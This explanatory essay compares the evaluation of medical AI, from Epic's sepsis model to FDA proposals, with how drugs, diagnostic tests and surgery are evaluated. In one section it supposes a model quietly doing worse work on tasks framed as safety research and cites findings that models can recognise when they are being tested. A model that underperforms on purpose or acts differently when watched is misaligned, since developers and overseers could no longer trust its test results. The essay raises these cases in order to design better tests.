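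Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own past patients, whereas the first had fixed weights. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. At each site, they chose the score threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

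| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The hospitals kept the first version running silently on the same patients, and its area under the curve was only 0.65 to 0.84. The second version scored higher at every site, perhaps partly because Epic had trained it on the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used to judge it. They did not test whether patients' outcomes improved.

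Training the model locally did not remove the differences between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The workload also differed, since the model would flag about 190 patients per 1,000 visits at Michigan and about 54 at MetroHealth.

The 60 per cent figure is generous because, on Epic's recommendation, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold caught only about 42 per cent of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that an alert would have made no difference.

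Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The problem probably extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own.

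Medical laboratories have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors who prescribe warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, need to know how long a patient's blood takes to clot in a test tube. Reagents from different manufacturers give different times for the same blood, so laboratories convert the result to an international normalised ratio:

INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI

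The ISI corrects for the reagent's sensitivity. Suppose one laboratory, using a reagent with an ISI of 1, finds that a patient's blood takes 2.25 times as long as normal to clot. Another, using a reagent with an ISI of 2, finds that it takes only 1.5 times as long. Both report an INR of 2.25, so doctors can use the same target range everywhere.

Hospitals can similarly set their own thresholds for a sepsis score, but no threshold could raise Michigan's area under the curve from 0.82 to MetroHealth's 0.92, because that measure does not depend on the threshold. The gap may partly reflect differences between the patients, since sepsis may be harder to pick out in a specialist centre full of very sick people. A good result at another hospital is therefore a reason to test the model silently on one's own patients, as Wong and colleagues effectively recommend, but it doesn't replace that test.

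### Boundaries without an order

Doses come in order, which helps researchers find the right one. If 20 mg and 40 mg of a drug both work safely, 30 mg very probably does too. When the net benefit rises to a single peak and then falls as the dose increases, the useful doses form one unbroken range, fully described by its lower and upper limits.

Boundaries also take fewer tests to find when the values are ordered, as doses are. Suppose a drug does nothing at 0 mg and works at 80 mg. Researchers who keep testing the midpoint can find the lowest effective dose to within 5 mg in four tests, because each test halves the remaining interval. A developer who wants to know which of 16 makes of scanner a program works with may have to test all 16, because the developer can infer little about one make from the results for two others.

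Intermediate cases are even harder to define for images and sentences. Someone could average two X-rays pixel by pixel, but the result might not look like any possible patient. Small differences can also have large effects. In an adversarial attack, one of the risks Ratti and Zuchowski mention, someone tampers with a system to make it fail, for example by altering an image in ways a person would hardly notice. In the British chatbot study, two people described the same emergency in similar words and received opposite advice. If a model handles two cases correctly, that is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle a case that seems to lie between them.

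With generative models, the outputs vary as well. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's warning that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit devices that use these models.

The contrast with medicine is only partial. A model's alarm threshold, the resolution of an image and a patient's age all have an order, while the type of cancer, one of the most important dimensions of a cancer drug, does not. Sunitinib's success against kidney cancer did not show that it would work against breast cancer, and researchers eventually tested it on its own in 32 types of cancer. Theory sometimes provides a way to group cases that have no order. Doctors choose patients for trastuzumab by a molecular marker, and a "basket trial" enrols patients with different cancers that share such a marker. AI developers could likewise group scanners that process images with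 the same software, and test a model on a few from each group. This saves work only if the grouping reflects something the model responds to, which is difficult to know for an opaque model.

Random sampling works even when the cases have no order. If a program makes no serious errors on n randomly chosen cases, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors is below 3/n, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 cases. This rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p. The estimate applies only to patients like those in the sample, and it does not identify the patients for whom errors are likely. A hospital that knows only the average error rate therefore has no rule for when to avoid using the program, whereas a doctor can avoid giving a drug too late if they know it stops working three hours after a stroke.

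### Products without a single use

People use one general-purpose model for many unrelated tasks, so good results on one task are much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on another than a licensed drug's trials are of how the drug will perform in its approved use.

Asking a chatbot for medical advice is partly comparable to off-label prescribing, in which doctors use a drug outside its approved uses, as they already do with many cancer drugs. Those doctors know which uses are approved, can use pharmacology to judge whether the drug might help, and are responsible for the decision. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have none of these safeguards. A general-purpose model with no approved medical use also has no label to define which medical uses are off-label.

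RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks the agency identified. The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how much the software does, from only providing information to acting fully autonomously, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Covington notes that the paper leaves open which generative tools count as medical devices.

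The agency is also considering a "competency-based approach" modelled on how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Lenz says manufacturers would first use benchmarks to test a device's clinical knowledge, analytical ability and safety. They would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, such as a silent trial, conversations with standardised patients (people trained to act out an illness) or a prospective study. Periodic re-evaluation would follow, as it does for many doctors.

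Comparing a chatbot to a medical student works better than comparing it to a drug, because medical schools also have to judge someone who will face problems no examiner has thought of. They do this by testing students on a sample of problems. A student who answers 200 varied questions well, and then works safely under supervision, can probably handle many other problems.

That inference relies on experience with people, though. An examiner can assume that a student who diagnoses rare diseases will also notice when a patient is talking about somebody else, but developers cannot safely assume that a model's abilities go together in the same way. A model's errors can also affect more patients than a doctor's. If one doctor misunderstands a drug interaction, only that doctor's patients are at risk, whereas every hospital using the same model may make the same mistake.

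Doctors need a general licence, but hospitals also decide which procedures each doctor may perform. A qualified surgeon may have permission to remove an appendix but not to operate on a heart. A hospital could similarly allow a general-purpose model to summarise records after one set of tests and to suggest diagnoses only after another. The idea of an intervention ensemble still applies to each permitted use, because each can have its own users, safeguards and evidence. The FDA's approach remains a proposal, and MedTech Dive reported after its publication that no medical device on the market was yet using generative AI in a regulated way.

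### Behaviour that depends on the purpose of a task

A molecule has the same chemical properties whether a patient takes it in a trial or at home. But the wording of a language model's instructions may reveal to the model why somebody is asking, so its developers cannot assume that it will behave the same way in use as it did in a test.

Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks, describing half as safety research and half as research into making models more capable. The model completes 10 per cent of the tasks described as safety research and 16 per cent of those described as capability research, without disclosing that it is doing worse work on the former. A developer who tested it only on tasks described as capability research would overestimate how much it could contribute to safety research.

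A model might also respond to signs that somebody is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use at rates well above chance. This does not show that the models behave differently in tests, but they could, so a good score is weaker evidence that a model will behave well in ordinary use.

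The problem is much smaller for IDx-DR or a mammography program, which receives an image and no statement of purpose. It matters most for language models that hold conversations or carry out long tasks.

People react to tests too. Some patients' blood pressure rises whenever a doctor measures it, so doctors give them a portable monitor to wear at home. To learn how doctors normally behave, researchers sometimes send actors posing as patients to clinics unannounced. The equivalent for software is a silent trial on live cases. Since the inputs come from ordinary care, they contain few clues that the model is being tested. This works less well for a system that acts on its own, such as one that orders tests and waits for the results, because the hospital would have to block or simulate its actions.

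Developers can also test for the effect directly by randomising the stated purpose, much as drug researchers randomise treatment. By the rule of thumb used for trials, detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 per cent takes about 16 × 0.13 × 0.87/0.06², or 500, independent items for each stated purpose. If the results match, the developers have some reason to trust their other tests, at least for the stated purposes they tried.

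### Tests that are easier with software

AI systems are easier to test than drugs in some ways. Two models can process the same patient record, whereas a patient cannot take two drugs for the same heart attack and have a separate outcome from each. Wong and colleagues, for example, compared both versions of the sepsis model on the same patients.

Such a comparison can need far fewer cases. Suppose an old version of a diagnostic program is right 90 per cent of the time and a new one 92 per cent. With separate groups of patients, the usual rule of thumb gives about 3,300 cases per group, or 6,600 in all. If both versions assess the same cases, the approximate number is:

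n = 8c/d²

Here d is the difference in accuracy and c is the share of cases in which exactly one version is right. If only the new version is right in 4 per cent of cases and only the old version in 2 per cent, then c is 0.06 and d is 0.02. About 1,200 cases are then enough. A hospital could run this test on stored records whenever it received an update, and compare rival products at the same time.

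Researchers can also change one part of an AI system's input and leave the rest alone. DeGrave and his co-authors swapped the letters on two X-rays to see how the network's prediction changed. Drug researchers cannot make a patient 20 years older to see whether a drug still works. Developers can also restore an earlier version of their software, whereas a patient cannot undo a dose.

These advantages help with exploration and partly compensate for the difficulty of drawing boundaries, since developers can try many more inputs. They do not help developers learn the effects of acting on an output. Rerunning the pneumonia model on old records a thousand times would not have shown what would happen to asthmatic patients sent home. Outside researchers may also be unable to rerun a commercial model, especially if its supplier has withdrawn the version they want to test.

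### Other medical models for AI

Diagnostic tests are a closer model than drugs for a program that reads images. A blood test helps a patient only if somebody acts on the result, so researchers usually ask whether it measures what it should, then whether it identifies the disease, and finally whether patients do better when doctors use it. The last question may require a randomised trial, as with drugs. The comparison is imperfect because a glucose test measures a known substance, while a network may reach the right answer by relying on image features that aren't signs of the disease.

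Surgery is a useful model when results depend on the user. Surgeons get better at a new operation with practice, and often alter the technique as they learn. The IDEAL framework (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) allows for this by having surgeons report their changes openly before a technique is stable enough for a large trial. DECIDE-AI similarly allows changes during small live studies. Surgery is a weaker model for software updates, because surgeons learn a new technique one by one, whereas a company can change its software everywhere at once.

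A "complex intervention" is a programme with many interacting parts, such as a specialised stroke unit. Hawe, Shiell and Riley argued in *Complex interventions* (2004) that such programmes can keep the same functions everywhere while taking different forms. For a sepsis alert, the fixed function might be that a qualified person assesses each flagged patient within 30 minutes. One hospital could assign this to a nurse using a tablet, as Duke did, and another to a doctor in the emergency department. Drawing on the drug literature, McCradden and colleagues similarly treat an AI model as one part of a larger arrangement of care. But if the form can differ, almost any local variation might count as the same intervention, which would make a failed trial hard to interpret.

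| Medical model | AI systems it fits best | What to borrow | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | A fixed version with a specific medical use | Exploration of boundaries, then a randomised trial | Software changes and depends heavily on its setting |
| Diagnostic tests | Programs that classify images or estimate risk | Accuracy measures, local calibration, trials of the test with the treatment that follows | A model may rely on shortcuts instead of a known substance |
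| Surgery | Tools whose results depend on the user's skill | Reported changes during development, attention to learning | Software can change everywhere overnight |
| Complex interventions | Alerts and assistants that reorganise people's work | Fixed functions with local forms, study of how staff respond | It is hard to tell which part caused the result |

A hospital can use several of these comparisons for one product. It could treat a sepsis score as a diagnostic test when choosing the threshold, and the nurses' response as a complex intervention when planning shifts. It could then randomise wards to find out whether fewer patients die when the score is used. An autonomous system that interviews patients, prescribes and follows them up is harder to classify. It resembles a doctor more than anything in the table, but medicine has no experience of licensing a practitioner that works in many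 clinics at once and may be replaced by a new version within a month.
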